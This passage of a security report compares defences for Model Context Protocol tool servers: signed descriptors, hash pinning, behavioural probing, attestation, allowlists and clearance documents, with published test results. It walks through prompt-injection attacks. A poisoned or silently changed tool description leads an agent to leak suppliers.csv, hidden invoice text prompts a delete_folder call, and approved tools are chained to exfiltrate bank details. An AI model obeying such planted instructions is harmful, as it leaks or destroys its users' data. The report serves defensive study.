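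The host also has to learn of the revocation. If it can't reach the revocation list, it can refuse every tool, which lets a network fault stop the firm's work, or carry on with old information, which helps an attacker who can block the list. Short expiry dates limit the damage even if no message reaches the host, but the supplier then has to sign repeatedly, and a key that software uses every hour is easier to steal than one kept in a safe.

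TUF splits this risk between its roles. The timestamp key is used often and can stay online, but the root keys are needed so rarely that they can be kept offline. The root role can also require signatures from, say, three of five people, so an attacker can't sign for it with one stolen key. With Sigstore, there is no long-lived signing key to steal, so the obvious target is the supplier's login account.

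### MCP does not require signed descriptors

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol defines fields for a tool's name, title, description, icons, schemas and annotations. It has no field for a signature and doesn't require a host to verify one. A supplier can sign a descriptor with an extension such as Assay's, but a host that doesn't support the extension will treat the descriptor as unsigned.

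No official change to Model Context Protocol on signing tool definitions appears to be close. In late November 2026, the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals listed none on the subject. Draft proposals could exist outside that index, because under the *SEP Guidelines* a proposal remains a draft pull request until a working group or the core maintainers sponsor it. However, the protocol's own security interest group lists tool identity as an open problem, according to Chen and colleagues.

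*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), written outside the MCP project, proposed a security layer that wraps MCP messages and signs them and tool definitions. Sharif, who works for the company CyberSecAI, published a second version in August. Both versions are Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, so their publication doesn't show that the task force or the MCP project supports the idea.

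A protocol can require signing from the start. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a comparison of agent protocols, covers one called LMOS, in which an agent must sign the document that describes its capabilities. The signing key belongs to a decentralized identifier, a name that its owner can link to public keys without a central registrar. MCP would have to add such a rule to an ecosystem that already has many unsigned tools.

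### ETDI ties signed definitions to OAuth

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, an extension to MCP. The supplier signs a definition that contains the tool's name, description, schemas, version and required permissions. For invoice-reader, the host would then do the following:

1. It checks the signature with the supplier's public key. If the signature is missing or invalid, it can hide the tool, show a warning or block calls.
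2. It looks for a version that the user has already approved.
3. If the tool or its version is new, or the content has changed under the same version number, it asks the user for approval.
4. It stores the version, permissions and hash of the definition.

The host could get the supplier's key bundled with its own software, from a trusted registry or through a certificate authority. In a second form of the design, an OAuth identity provider issues a signed token containing the tool's identifier and version. The host then needs to trust a few identity providers instead of a key for every supplier, and a provider can revoke a supplier's credentials centrally. This token identifies the tool to the host, unlike an access token, which the host presents to a server.

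Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" to mean impersonation. In their example, an attacker copies the description of a well-known company's document scanner and names that company as the maker. ETDI should stop this as long as the host knows the real company's key. It doesn't stop tool poisoning in this report's sense, because an attacker can put hidden instructions in a description and sign it under their own name. The user would still have to spot the problem at the approval step.

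The published procedure also doesn't reject old versions by default. When a server offers an older signed definition than the one the user approved, the host logs a warning, and the developer decides what happens next. If the developer adds no rule, the pseudo-code records the old version as approved. TUF uses version numbers to prevent this kind of rollback.

Bhatt and colleagues built a prototype of ETDI on MCP's Python kit, which shows how signing could fit into MCP. They base their case for its security on its design and give no success rates against attacks, so the paper doesn't show how much signing would help in practice. They also give no timings, though they expect token checks to add delay and repeated approval requests to annoy users.

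### In a layered defence, most of the gain came from other layers

In their experiments with slightly altered descriptors, Jamshidi and colleagues also tested three defences. The first accepts a descriptor only with a valid signature. In the second, another language model reviews the descriptor and the proposed call. The third applies fixed rules that block risky patterns as the agent runs. Against tool poisoning, the results were:

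| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless calls refused | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 41.2% | 6.5% | 4.83 s |
| Signatures | 47.0% | 8.2% | 5.07 s |
| Fixed rules | 51.5% | 12.9% | 5.47 s |
| Review by a second model | 63.6% | 18.8% | 5.87 s |
| All three | 72.2% | 21.6% | 6.45 s |

Signatures alone raised the share of blocked attacks by 5.8 percentage points, and the reviewing model alone raised it by 22.4. All three defences together raised it by 31 points, so most of the improvement over the baseline doesn't come from cryptography. Signatures were the least disruptive defence, adding about a quarter of a second and causing few extra refusals of harmless calls. With all three defences on, the agent refused more than a fifth of legitimate calls, which few firms would accept for routine work.

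The small gain is expected, because a poisoned descriptor that the attacker registers and signs is authentic. Jamshidi and colleagues claim only that signatures protect against rug pulls. The 5.8-point gain is also hard to interpret. A signature check always returns the same result for the same bytes and key, so it should catch every descriptor altered after signing and none poisoned beforehand. A partial gain suggests that the test mixed the two cases, or that what the models refused varied from run to run.

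More oddly, 15% of the rug-pull trials still ended in an unsafe call with every defence on, although a strict check should reject any descriptor that someone changes without the signing key. Perhaps some of the changed descriptors had valid new signatures, as they would if the supplier made the change. In any case, the 15% doesn't measure how often signatures fail.

### Signing each call instead of the descriptor

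Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, use signatures for something else. Their "manifest" is a record of one tool call, and the signer is the organisation that runs the agent, not the tool's supplier. A call to invoice-reader would go through these steps:

1. The firm's software turns the model's request into a record with the task, the tool, the requested access and a timestamp.
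2. It checks the record against the firm's policy and refuses unauthorised tools, excessive access and expired timestamps.
3. It puts the record in canonical form, hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the model can't read.
4. Before the tool runs, a verifier checks the signature.
5. The software adds the accepted record to a transparency log and exports evidence for auditors.

Signing a request can show that nobody altered or repeated it between the policy check and the tool. It doesn't show who wrote invoice-reader's descriptor. If a poisoned description leads the model to make a harmful request that the policy allows, that request will still be signed with the firm's own key.

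The team ran batches of up to 50,000 generated records and inserted invalid ones, including expired, altered and repeated requests. In four simulated settings, such as healthcare and finance, the system rejected between 98.7% and 99.4% of the invalid requests, and verification took under 5 milliseconds on average. The team then switched off one component at a time:

| Configuration | Invalid requests accepted | Repeated requests detected | Audit completeness |
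|---|---|---|---|
| All components | 0.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| No signing | 18.7% | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| No timestamp check | 11.4% | 22.8% | 96.0% |
| No transparency log | 1.9% | 98.5% | 42.3% |
| No canonical form | 6.7% | 95.2% | 91.1% |

Signing made the largest difference to how many invalid requests got through. The timestamp check provided most of the protection against repeated requests, as expected, since a copied request still has a valid signature. The log mattered mainly for the audit. The policy check was on in every configuration and rejects requests for excessive access before any signature exists, so those rejections aren't evidence for signing. Gaps in the other checks are a more plausible cause of the remaining 0.8% than forged signatures, which should be practically impossible.

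These figures warrant caution despite their apparent precision. The paper's table of experimental settings still has placeholders such as "specify actual value" in place of the number of runs and the model settings, and the paper doesn't make clear which signature algorithm the team used. The requests were synthetic, and the tests used only two signing keys.

Jamshidi and colleagues found that verification succeeded only about 80% of the time at every batch size, and they attribute many of the failures to delays between revoking a key and updating the verifiers. In the largest batch, one key was involved in more than 7,400 revocation errors, while the other key did over 80% of the signing. Anyone who stole the busier key could sign requests that every verifier would accept, and revoking that key would interrupt most of the system's calls.

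## How can a host tell that an approved tool has changed?

In a rug pull, the supplier usually holds the signing key, so the changed descriptor can have a valid signature. To notice the change, the host has to keep a record of what the user approved and compare it with what the server offers now.

### A rug pull on invoice-reader

Suppose the supplier of invoice-reader turns hostile, or an attacker takes over its account:

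1. On 1 September the firm installs the package. The host requests the tool list, shows the user the description "Extract the supplier, date and total from a PDF invoice", and stores the user's approval under the name `read_invoice`.
2. On 20 September the host sends another `tools/list` request. The server returns `read_invoice` with an extra text field, `context`, and a new description that instructs the model to fill it with the contents of `suppliers.csv`.
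3. The host places the new descriptor in the model's context.
4. The user asks for the total on an invoice. The model reads `suppliers.csv` with another tool and copies it into the call.
5. The host finds an approval for `read_invoice` and sends the call without asking.

The host attached its approval to the tool's name, which never changed. The supplier may not need to ship an update, because a package can contain both the approved descriptor and its replacement, as in the WhatsApp demonstration.

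A host can't rely on the model to notice that a tool has changed. Metere cites benchmark tests in which models with permissive instructions completely failed to notice a schema that changed after the first listing. Ordinary software in the host can more reliably compare the current schema with the approved one.

### Pinning the descriptor

Pinning attaches the approval to the descriptor's content:

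1. When the user approves a tool, the host puts the complete descriptor in canonical form and computes its SHA-256 hash. It stores the hash and the text under the server's identity and the tool's name.
2. Whenever a new tool list arrives, the host hashes each descriptor again before the model sees any of them.
3. If a hash matches the stored one, the host passes the descriptor to the model.
4. If a hash differs, or the tool is new, the host keeps the descriptor away from the model and blocks calls to the tool.
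5. The host shows the user the old and new text side by side. If the user accepts the change, the host replaces the record.

The hash should cover the whole descriptor. A host that hashed only the tool's description would miss an instruction added to the schema, where each parameter has its own description that the model also reads. The hash should leave out values that apply to the tool list as a whole, such as how long the host may reuse the list, because they can change even when the tools have not.

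The host also needs a reliable way to identify the server. It can use the address it connects to for docs.example and the hash of the installed package for invoice-reader, but it should not rely on the name a server reports for itself. Metere recommends filing each record under an identity that the host has verified cryptographically. Otherwise, an attacker's substitute server could supply the first descriptor, and the host would treat that as the approved version.

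After a mismatch, the host shouldn't just keep showing the model the old text. The tool may now interpret its arguments differently, so a call written for the old version could do something the user didn't intend.

Developers don't have to write all of this themselves. Chen and colleagues note that Vercel's AI SDK, a kit for building AI applications, documents functions named `fingerprintTools` and `detectToolDrift`.

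### Honest updates cause most of the alarms

A hash changes as much for a corrected spelling mistake as for a hidden instruction. If the firm uses twenty tool servers and each changes a descriptor once a month, the user gets about one approval request every working day. After nineteen harmless corrections, the user will probably accept the twentieth change without reading it. An attacker therefore has a reason to wait for this approval fatigue before adding a hidden instruction.

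Ignoring small edits would be a bad remedy, because the manipulated descriptors in the tests by Jamshidi and colleagues differed from harmless ones by as little as a clause. A signature from the supplier's pinned key only rules out tampering by anyone other than the supplier. Having fewer people decide seems more promising. An administrator at the firm could review each change once for everybody, with the altered words highlighted, though this would cause some delay. The firm can also hold back updates to local packages and review them in batches. It can't do this for the remote tools at docs.example, because the operator decides when they change.

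### How the July 2026 rules affect the comparison

The July revision of MCP gives hosts two ways to learn that their copy of a tool list is out of date, and both depend on the server's cooperation.

A server can notify the host when its tools change. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) requires the client to request these notices by opening a stream with `toolsListChanged` set to true. The server's reply lists the kinds of notice it has agreed to send, so the client should check that this one is included. Even then, the server "should" send the notice but is not required to. The revision also removed the redelivery of missed messages over HTTP, so a host that loses its connection would do well to fetch the tool list again when it reconnects. Notices from an honest supplier prompt the host to compare the current tools with the approved ones promptly, but a hostile supplier can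 choose not to send them.

The other mechanism is `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat a result as fresh. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) sets it to 300,000, or five minutes. The value is a hint, and the server may change its tools before the time runs out. While the host reuses the approved list, the model still receives the approved descriptions, so caching delays both the arrival of a poisoned description and its detection. But calls still go to the live server, which may already be running different code.

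In *TTL for List Results*, the proposal behind this rule, McCaffrey (2026) acknowledges that a malicious server could set an excessively long caching period, but considers the risk minimal because clients may ignore the hint. That holds only if developers know when their software is following it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python kit caches tool lists by default whenever the server permits it, for up to 24 hours. A developer who requests the list before each call to compare hashes may therefore be comparing the approved list with a stored copy of itself. Setting the option `cache_mode="refresh"` sends the request to the server.

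The rules on the list's contents help a little more:

- The recommended consistent order of tools matters to a host that hashes the whole list at once, but not to one that hashes each tool.
- The list must not vary between connections, but after step-up authorization a file-writing tool may appear for the first time. A hash of the whole list would then change even though no existing tool had, which is another reason to hash tools separately.
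- Long lists arrive in pages, and the client may cache each page separately. If the tools change between two fetches, the host may see a tool twice or not at all, so it should start again from the first page before it reports a change.

A host can't tell from a newly fetched tool list what the next call will do, because the server can return the approved descriptor and then run different code.

### New code behind the same descriptor

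Suppose the operator of docs.example deploys a version of its file-reading tool that also sends a copy of each file to collect.example. The name, description and schema stay the same, so the descriptor's hash does too. Even if the operator published a signed package, the signature wouldn't show that the server was running that package.

Local tools are easier to check because the firm can hash the installed files, but it has to hash every dependency too. Seven tools changed during Chen and colleagues' eleven weeks of testing. Three of them changed after the team reinstalled the same versions, because the tools' software kit accepted a wide range of versions of a validation library, and a newer version worded its error messages differently. Three others were weather tools whose content had changed. The seventh recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, and within 55 days its answers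 had nothing in common with the recorded ones, by the team's measure. Any method that monitors behaviour has to allow for apparently legitimate changes like these.

### ProbeID compares answers with recorded ones

ProbeID, Chen and colleagues' method, asks a tool questions whose answers the host already has. When the user approves the tool, the host generates up to 512 valid test calls, called probes, from its schema. They include extreme values and different combinations of optional fields. The host stores the answers after removing details such as timestamps and request identifiers. Later it sends a random selection of $m$ probes and accepts the tool only if

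$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d(y_i, r_i) \;\le\; s+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the new answer to probe $i$, and $r_i$ is the recorded one. The distance $d$ ranges from 0, for identical answers, to 1. The average distance between the genuine tool's answers when it is given the same probe twice is $s$, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error, which the team set at 0.05.

For a tool that always answers consistently, $s$ is zero, so the limit is 0.06 with 512 probes and 0.24 with 32. A refusal is guaranteed, with 95% probability, only if the replacement's true average distance is more than twice that limit. If the host scores each answer only as the same or different, 32 probes give this guarantee only against a replacement that differs on about half of them.

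ProbeID can also pick the approved tool out of several with the same description, which might happen when impostors join a public registry. If each impostor's average distance exceeds the genuine tool's by at least $\gamma$, the number of probes needed for $N$ candidates is

$$m > \frac{2}{\gamma^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the host needs 48 probes for nine candidates and 66 for ninety, so extra impostors add few probes. But the host must send those probes to every candidate. The result assumes that the genuine tool is among the candidates and that one answer doesn't affect the next.

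The team first tested this choice on 450 cases built from stored answers of real tools. Each case had eight impostors with a copied description and altered or missing values. ProbeID chose correctly in 95.6% of cases with at most 12 probes, while methods that compare descriptions did about as well as chance. Checking only whether answers were identical worked as well as ProbeID's distance formula, so the evidence supports probing in general rather than that formula in particular. The cases were also somewhat favourable to probing, because the team included a tool only if its probes could distinguish it from at least one impostor.

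The more relevant experiment for a rug pull replaced approved tools with changed ones. It used probes recorded for 77 tools, ten of which had altered replacements. For eight of the ten, a test for identical answers accepted the replacement in 15.4% of checks with 8 probes, 0.6% with 32 and none with 64. ProbeID's graded distance needed 512 probes to reach zero. Neither method rejected a genuine tool. The other two replacements passed every time because no recorded probe tested what had changed.

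A further study of 38 read-only tools, with rules fixed in advance, found that subtle changes often went undetected. A replacement that gave a different answer to one input in twenty passed the check for 14 of 22 local tools.

Chen and colleagues also placed the check in front of an agent that worked through 16 tasks:

| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with a wrong value | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
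| Tasks affected | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |

The agent scored full marks for task success in both conditions, so that score alone would not have revealed the wrong values. All 20 remaining errors came from two tools. With one, the agent had to create an object before querying it, and the probes had skipped that step. The other's schema allowed only seven distinct probes.

ProbeID can't detect the new version of docs.example that copies files to collect.example, because every answer stays correct. It also misses a change that affects only one supplier's bank details unless a probe requests them. A single wrong field in a long answer barely changes the average, and with forty records in one answer the distance was 0.002. If the tool was already compromised at approval, the recorded answers are wrong.

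A server that recognises the probes could answer them correctly and misbehave on every other request. Choosing probes at random makes this harder, but the agent test sent each tool's whole collection of probes at every check, so a remote operator could record them all the first time. The team didn't test an attacker who adapts in this way.

Probes also run the tool, so the firm must limit them to read-only calls or a test copy. A full check can take minutes on a slow remote server, and someone has to record a new set of answers each time they legitimately change.

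### ACLE-MCP asks which software is running

Remote attestation gives evidence of which software a machine has loaded. A component outside the application, such as a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), records hashes of that software. It signs the hashes together with a random number from the requester, which shows that the evidence is new. A verifier then compares the hashes with the expected ones.

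Many systems check this once, when a connection opens. ACLE-MCP, Ding and colleagues' design, ties the check to a single call. If the firm's agent wanted to overwrite a file on docs.example, the call would go like this:

1. The host sets the limits of the call, including the tool, the file, the permitted arguments and any other services that docs.example may involve.
2. A verifier obtains evidence from the software that will handle the call. It checks the evidence and signs a result with a short expiry.
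3. A separate service combines this result with the host's OAuth permission and the limits in a signed lease, which only the holder of the host's key can use.
4. The host sends the call with its access token, the lease and proof that it holds the key.
5. A gate in front of the tool checks all of these and confirms that the software named in the lease is the software about to run. Only then does the tool start. A single-use lease can't be used again.

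Low-risk calls can skip these steps and use OAuth alone if both the firm and the operator allow it.

To find out what each check contributes, the team removed them one at a time and ran 190 attacks against each version:

| Check removed | Attacks blocked | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Nothing |
| Proof of the host's key | 89.5% | Stolen tokens and leases |
| Freshness of the evidence | 89.5% | Calls that relied on old evidence |
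| Attestation | 84.2% | Compromised or substituted software |
| Limits on other services | 84.2% | Undeclared proxies and requests to internal services |
| Signed record of the result | 78.9% | Missing or forged records |

All 30 harmless calls succeeded in every version. The table shows that each check does something the others don't. The percentages are less informative because they depend on how many attacks of each kind the team wrote.

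A second test used six kinds of misuse by agents, such as calling the wrong tool or running steps in the wrong order. The full design blocked all six, while OAuth alone and attestation at connection time blocked none. A version with detailed rules for each call but no attestation blocked five, so this test is better evidence about precise permissions than about detecting changed software.

The gate's effectiveness depended heavily on how old it allowed the evidence to be. It blocked every simulated attack that swapped the software between the check and the call when it accepted evidence up to 50 milliseconds old. It blocked 60% of them at 500 milliseconds and none at five seconds. The exact figures depend on the delays built into the simulation, but they show why a check made hours before a call is weak evidence that the software is still the same.

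The main experiments simulated the attestation, the OAuth login and the proof of the host's key. In separate trials, the team connected a real login service, MCP's Python kit and a software version of a TPM, and confirmed that they worked together. The team didn't measure the speed of real security hardware, and the TPM evidence didn't cover all of the design's claims about the running software.

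Attestation and probing miss different changes at docs.example:

| Change | Descriptor hash | ProbeID | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code returns false bank details | Missed | Caught if a probe asks for them | Caught if the evidence covers the code |
| New code also copies files elsewhere | Missed | Missed | Caught if the evidence covers the code |
| The same code reads altered data | Missed | Caught if a probe reaches the data | Missed unless the evidence covers the data |

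Chen and colleagues tested a case like the last row by running official file and memory servers on tampered data. Eight probes were enough to identify the genuine server in every trial. Attesting the program alone would not have revealed the tampering, because the program was unchanged.

### What attestation requires from the operator

A firm can send probes to docs.example without asking anyone for new software. For ACLE-MCP, the operator of docs.example would have to do most of the work:

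- It must run the tool on a platform that can produce signed evidence, and keep the list of acceptable software up to date with every release.
- It must place the gate in front of every protected tool, outside the application's control, and close any route around it.
- It must declare the other services that the tool uses, or send their traffic through something that can enforce the limits.
- For calls with serious consequences, it may have to produce a signed record of what ran.

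The firm and the operator also need a verifier and a lease service that they both trust. A small supplier may find all this hard to justify for a tool that reads invoices.

The design protects the firm better against an intruder at docs.example than against the operator itself. Ding and colleagues assume that nobody can bypass the gate, but the operator or its hosting platform controls it. The operator also sets the policy that lists acceptable software. An operator who wanted to copy the firm's files could add the new version to that list, and the attestation would then correctly show that approved software was running. To prevent this, the firm would need an independent party to run the gate and review each release before its hash is added to the list.

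## How do the three controls work together on a single tool call?

The operator of docs.example may never agree to attestation. The firm can still put several checks around each call, and most of them run in its own host or on its own network. Suppose docs.example offers the tools `read_file`, `save_file` and `delete_folder`, and the user asks the agent to save a corrected copy of the March invoice. With signatures, scopes and an egress policy all in place, the call goes like this:

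1. Publisher and descriptor: before the model sees the `save_file` descriptor, the host checks its signature, if it has one, against the trust root. The host also compares the descriptor's hash with the one the user approved.
2. Tool allowlist: the model writes a call to `save_file`. The host finds that name on the firm's list of permitted tools for docs.example.
3. Token: the host attaches the access token that auth.example issued for docs.example.
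4. Network destination: the firm's proxy confirms that the host may connect to docs.example on port 443.
5. Scope: docs.example confirms that the token is meant for it and includes `files:write`, then runs the tool.
6. Log entry: the host records the tool, the arguments and the outcome. It would also have recorded a refusal at any earlier step.

After step 3, the top of the request looks roughly like this:

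```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: docs.example
Authorization: Bearer (access token)
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: save_file
```

A proxy that terminates TLS can read the last line and apply the tool allowlist a second time, which helps if a bug in the host skips step 2.

A call that overwrites another supplier's contract would still pass all six steps, because none of them compares the call with the user's request.

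For the local tool, `read_invoice`, the host can check the signature on the whole package as well as the descriptor. It consults the allowlist as before, then sends the call through a local pipe without an access token, because under the Model Context Protocol local servers should take credentials from their environment. The network check comes last, when invoice-reader is already running and tries to connect to ocr.example.

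### Which check stops which attack

The table covers four attacks. In it, an "excessive token" is one with more permissions than the task needs. A misled agent or a thief could use the extra permissions.

| Attack | Check that can stop it | Local server | Remote server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned descriptor | Review at approval, then hash comparison | Covers the descriptor and the installed files | Covers the descriptor; no reach over the code |
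| Unapproved tool | Tool allowlist in the host | Covers the host's calls; no reach over what the package does on its own | Covers the host's calls; no reach over another program that has the token |
| Excessive token | Narrow scopes, which the server checks | No reach, because the server uses a key from its environment | Covers every call; no reach over misuse within the granted scopes |
| Unlisted host | Egress policy | Covers every connection the package makes | No reach beyond the connection to the server |

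Scopes don't limit the local package's key, but a proxy that terminates TLS can partly compensate by refusing requests the tool doesn't need. Neither egress policies nor any other check in the table limits what a remote operator does with the files.

The first row relies on review at approval because a hostile supplier can sign a poisoned descriptor.

### A signed clearance document for each server

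Attested Tool-Server Admission, Metere's proposed extension to MCP, combines an identity check, a tool allowlist and a log in one gate inside the host. Metere's company makes Enclawed, a security-hardened agent, and wanted the agent to use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Connecting them in the obvious way would have given the model every tool those servers advertised. If one of those tools could delete all the user's messages, a hidden instruction could have triggered it.

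Under the extension, the operator of a server publishes a short signed file, called a clearance assertion, at a fixed address on the server's site. The one for docs.example might look like this:

```json
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "example.docs.files",
  "publisher": "docs-example",
  "version": "2.3.1",
  "clearance": "confidential",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["docs.example"],
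  "signerKeyId": "docs-example-2026",
  "signature": "(signature over the other fields)"
}
```

The `clearance` field gives the most sensitive level of data that the signer considers the server fit to handle. Enclawed's default scale runs from public (0) through internal (1), confidential (2), restricted (3) and restricted-plus (4) to SCI (5), a US government marking for intelligence material. Hospitals, banks and government bodies can use scales with their own labels. The host accepts a server at level $s$ for a required level $r$ only if

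$$\mathrm{rank}(s) \ge \mathrm{rank}(r)$$

If the firm requires "internal", the document above is sufficient because 2 is at least 1.

The firm sets the required level once for each server, and the gate doesn't inspect the data in a call. If the firm has admitted a server for internal data and the agent sends it a confidential contract, the gate won't detect the mismatch. Metere leaves that check to separate software that examines outgoing content.

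### The order of verification

The host fetches the document before it uses the server, and refuses the server at the first check that fails:

1. The document is well formed and includes `mcp-server` among its capabilities.
2. It has a signature and an identifier for the signing key.
3. The host's trust root contains that key.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The trust root allows that key to vouch for the stated level.
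6. The signature is valid for the document in canonical form.
7. The stated level is at least as high as the required one.
8. If the document lists permitted hosts, the server's address is among them.

The fifth check prevents a supplier from claiming a higher level than the firm allows. Suppose the firm's trust root authorizes the docs.example key for levels up to "internal". If the operator signs a document that claims "confidential", the host will refuse it even though the signature is genuine. Because a single failed check is enough for refusal, the order of the checks mostly affects how much work the host does and which reason it records, although Metere calls the order relevant to security.

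In the stricter version of Enclawed, the host locks the trust root immediately after start-up, so an attacker who later gains influence over the running agent can't add a key through the normal interface.

The eighth check uses `netAllowedHosts`, which lists the addresses from which a server may present the document. If an attacker copies the docs.example document to evil.example, the host refuses it there, and the attacker can't edit the list without invalidating the signature. The field doesn't limit where docs.example sends data, so it is not an egress policy. The operator of docs.example could forward every file to collect.example, and the document would remain valid. The field is also optional, and without it the same document is valid at any address.

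The document has no expiry date of its own. If the signer lowers docs.example from "confidential" to "internal" in October, an intruder who controls the site can keep serving the September document, and hosts will accept it until the signing key expires, if that key has an expiry date. Metere lists short-lived documents and online revocation of stolen keys as future work. Until then, a firm that learns of a stolen key has to remove it from its own trust root, which apparently means restarting the host if the trust root is locked.

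### A closed list of tools per server

Admitting docs.example doesn't permit all its tools. For each server, the host keeps an entry with the address, the required level and a closed list of allowed tools, and it won't call a server that has no entry. The firm might list `read_file` and `save_file`. Before each call, the host repeats the clearance check and looks for the requested tool's exact name on the list. If white text in an invoice leads the model to request `delete_folder`, the host refuses before it sends anything. Any tool the operator adds later also stays blocked until someone at the firm lists it.

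The firm's list can allow one tool and block another that needs the same scope. If `save_file` and `delete_folder` both need `files:write`, a token that permits one permits the other, but the firm can list only `save_file`. The firm can write this list without anyone's cooperation, although the operator of docs.example decides what `files:write` covers. A thief who copies the token can ignore the list and call `delete_folder` directly, but is still limited by the scope, because docs.example enforces it on every program that presents the token.

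A list of tool names doesn't protect against a rug pull that leaves the tool's name unchanged. Metere's document identifies the server and the signer but contains no tool descriptors, and he leaves later changes to a separate monitor, so the firm still needs to compare descriptor hashes.

### Two enforcement modes and one log

Enclawed comes in two versions that run the same clearance check but treat failure differently. The "enclaved" version, meant for regulated organisations, refuses the connection. The "open" version gives a warning, and the host may continue if its operator explicitly chooses to. Even then, it reports the check as failed, so other software can distinguish a warning from a pass. A firm could start with warnings to find out which servers would fail, then switch to refusals, but until it switches, a server with no valid document can still connect.

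Both versions record their decisions in a log:

| Event | When the host writes it | Details |
|---|---|---|
| `mcp.connect.allow` | The server passes, or enters by an approved alternative path | Level and signing key |
| `mcp.connect.deny` | The server fails in the enclaved version | Reason |
| `mcp.connect.warn` | The server fails in the open version | Reason |
| `mcp.tool.deny` | The requested tool is not on the list | Connection component and tool name |

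These events don't include the names of approved tools that the agent used. An auditor could find the blocked attempt to call `delete_folder`, but would need another record to learn which file `save_file` overwrote. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a gateway between an agent and its tool servers, has a fuller log entry with the agent, tool, parameters and outcome. Such entries are more useful after an attack, but they also put parts of the firm's documents in the log.

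Enclawed links each log entry to the one before with a hash, so deleting or backdating an old entry breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute the chain from the altered entry onwards, unless an outside witness holds an earlier hash. Enclawed supports such witnesses as an option. The Agentic AI Foundation observes that a record is only as trustworthy as whoever kept it, so witnesses matter if the firm has to convince anyone else that its log is accurate.

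### The Gmail example

Google runs an MCP server for Gmail at `gmailmcp.googleapis.com` but publishes no clearance document for it, so the host can't apply the eight checks. Instead, Enclawed includes a component, which Metere calls a bridge, that registers Google's address, the "internal" level and a closed list of tools for reading and composing mail, such as `list_labels`, `search_threads` and `create_draft`. The host accepts the bridge's own signed manifest in place of a document from Google, skips the clearance check and logs the connection as allowed.

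The signature on this path comes from whoever signed the bridge, not from Google. It shows that the signer chose to admit Google's server, and the host relies on TLS to confirm that it has reached Google's address. That may be enough for a well-known service. But the case that prompted the extension doesn't use its signed server document, and most of the practical protection comes from the tool list.

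The Gmail server also shows how scopes and tool lists combine. In Google's set-up guide, *Configure MCP server*, the developer adds scopes for reading, composing and modifying mail, plus a settings scope that only the `create_filter` tool needs. An agent that only searches mail and writes drafts could therefore hold a token that also lets it modify messages. The tool list keeps the agent from using the tools that need this permission. If the developer leaves out the settings scope, Google refuses `create_filter` whatever the host does.

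The firm has to know what the server offers before it can write the list. Google's *MCP Reference* includes a sample `tools/list` request that has no access token, so the firm can apparently review the tools before it gives the agent access to anyone's mailbox.

### What the tests measured

Metere reports that all 48 tests of the admission gate and the Google bridge passed. In the 20 adversarial tests, the host refused all 31 disguised tool names and all 12 invalid clearance documents, and accepted both valid documents. A simulated network connection counted outgoing requests, so the tests would have caught a host that refused a call only after sending it.

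A larger campaign used Llama 3.2, a language model running locally, as the attacker:

| Input from the model | Distinct examples | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names meant to evade the list | 27,025 | 0 |
| Forged clearance documents | 14,378 | 0 |

The evasive names included 9,012 with added spaces or control characters and 393 with look-alike or invisible characters. Others combined a permitted name with a forbidden one, as in `list_labels; delete_everything`. The largest group, 12,106 names, did not fit any of the categories.

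These totals are less impressive than they sound. The host accepts a name only if it exactly matches one on the list and refuses all other text in the same way, so a thousand more evasions would mostly repeat the same test. The campaign could have exposed a programming error, such as the host trimming spaces or ignoring capitalization before comparing, or sending the request too early. That is worth checking because such small errors do occur in security software.

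The forged documents are similar, because the model had no private key from the trust root and could only have produced a valid signature by a practically impossible guess. The 12 invalid documents in the smaller set are more informative, because each had one deliberate fault and had to fail at the expected check. The adversarial tests also showed that an earlier version of the gate didn't properly tie documents to a server's address, so Metere added the eighth check.

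None of this measures whether the approved tools are safe. A hidden instruction could make the agent search for a customer's bank details with `search_threads` and put them in a message with `create_draft`. Both tool names match the approved list exactly, so the gate would let both calls through.

Metere ran the tests on his own company's product. He published the 48 tests with the open version, so others can repeat them. He also tried the gate on Google's live Gmail server with a real token. An approved tool's call reached Google, and the host refused an unlisted tool before contacting the network.

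### Should MCP include this check or leave it to hosts?

Metere wants MCP to adopt his design as an optional addition. He accepts that anyone can build the gate today without changing MCP, but argues that a private format helps only the hosts that already understand it. If five vendors each define a clearance document, docs.example has to publish all five or choose which vendors' customers to serve. MCP's maintainers could reserve one address and approve one format and one order of checks. The official software kits could then switch the gate on by default, and hosts that don't want it would never fetch the document. He also expects the change to be harder to make once many hosts have been built to connect without checking.

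MCP's own *Design Principles* lends some support to this, since it favours one way of solving a problem over several competing ones. Competing solutions are already possible, because Sharif's draft proposes a separate signing layer with its own approach to identity.

The first argument for leaving admission to hosts is that little of the design needs the server's help. A firm can keep a tool list, choose between warnings and refusals, and write a log without agreeing anything with docs.example. Microsoft's gateway specification provides comparable controls through allow and deny lists, approval steps and call rate limits. Leaving admission to hosts also fits the architecture of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which is meant to make servers extremely easy to build and gives hosts the complex work. A clearance document, by contrast, would require each participating operator to have it signed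 with a key that its customers trust, and to replace it when its details change.

MCP covers admission more than Metere suggests. Model Context Protocol's *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls* describes a finished extension that lets administrators use their company's existing login system to control which MCP servers people there may use.

A common format wouldn't settle whom to trust either. Metere leaves each organisation to fill its own trust root, so one firm may trust a document that another doesn't. A supplier may also use the label "confidential" much more loosely than a hospital does, even if both give it the same rank.

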